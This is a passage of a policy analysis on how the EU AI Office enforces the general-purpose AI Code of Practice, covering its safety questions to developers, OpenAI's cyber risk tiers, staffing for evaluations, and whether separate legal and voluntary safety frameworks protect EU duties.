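Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor a model after release. It did not send the request to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them. Virkkunen did not name the recipients. A company that doesn't answer can receive a further request, and then a fine if it still doesn't reply.

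All four subjects matter under the Code, but as Virkkunen described them, none covers whether a company has followed its own EU Framework or set its acceptance criteria at a defensible level. The AI Office may be checking this privately, since signatories must give it their EU Frameworks and Model Reports. There is no public sign yet that it has tested a provider against the provider's own Framework.

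One such test could begin with public information. OpenAI has announced that GPT-6 Astra reached its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. The highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 repeats, almost word for word, the definition of "Critical" from the Preparedness Framework of April 2025. If OpenAI still uses that definition, Astra has reached the last cyber tier in the public summary. The Code requires a tier that the model has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a higher one and explain the safeguards it would require. OpenAI may already have done so in the full version, which the AI Office could read to find out.

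Other checks need more people. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff when the new powers began. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had wanted a safety unit of 100. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of models with systemic risk, and according to Martino Lena, Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. Officials inside a company could see whether staff actually use the EU Framework when deciding on a release, which is very hard to learn from a written answer.

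### Do separate documents protect the EU duty?

Keeping the EU duties separate from voluntary policies has clear advantages. When Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its duties under the Code did not change. It still has to assess the risks it dropped from its voluntary policy, and it can't use that policy's argument about competitors to excuse an unacceptable risk in Europe. Companies can also experiment more freely in a voluntary document, since they would set fewer ambitious goals if each one became a legal duty.

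The legal document could become a minimum that nobody in the company uses, while the real decisions follow the voluntary one. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as designed to meet "baseline legal requirements" and leaves practices that go further to the Preparedness Framework. This fits poorly with the Code, which requires an EU Framework to be at least state of the art. If a company has a better method for managing the same risk in the same model, that method probably belongs in its EU Framework already. A company can properly say it goes "beyond the law" when it works on other risks, on models that the law doesn't cover, or on experimental methods, but not when it applies its best protection against a risk that the Code requires it to manage.

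The Code requires signatories to carry out the processes in their EU Frameworks and report each year on any failure to do so. If a company's staff ignored the EU Framework and followed the voluntary one, an honest assessment would show it. But the company writes that assessment itself, so the AI Office would have to compare it with other evidence, such as the records of key decisions that signatories must keep and supply on request under Measure 10.1.

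Separate documents give much less protection if the whole industry retreats. When only one company weakens its policy, the others still provide a standard of comparison, but if they all do, signatories will find it easier to defend lenient tiers and narrow safety margins as the best that anyone does, even if the wording of their EU Frameworks stays the same. The AI Office could respond by citing research, the companies' earlier policies, or what Anthropic still recommends to everyone else. It would be in a stronger position if it collected that evidence now and published its own guidance on the state of the art before the companies next revise their policies.
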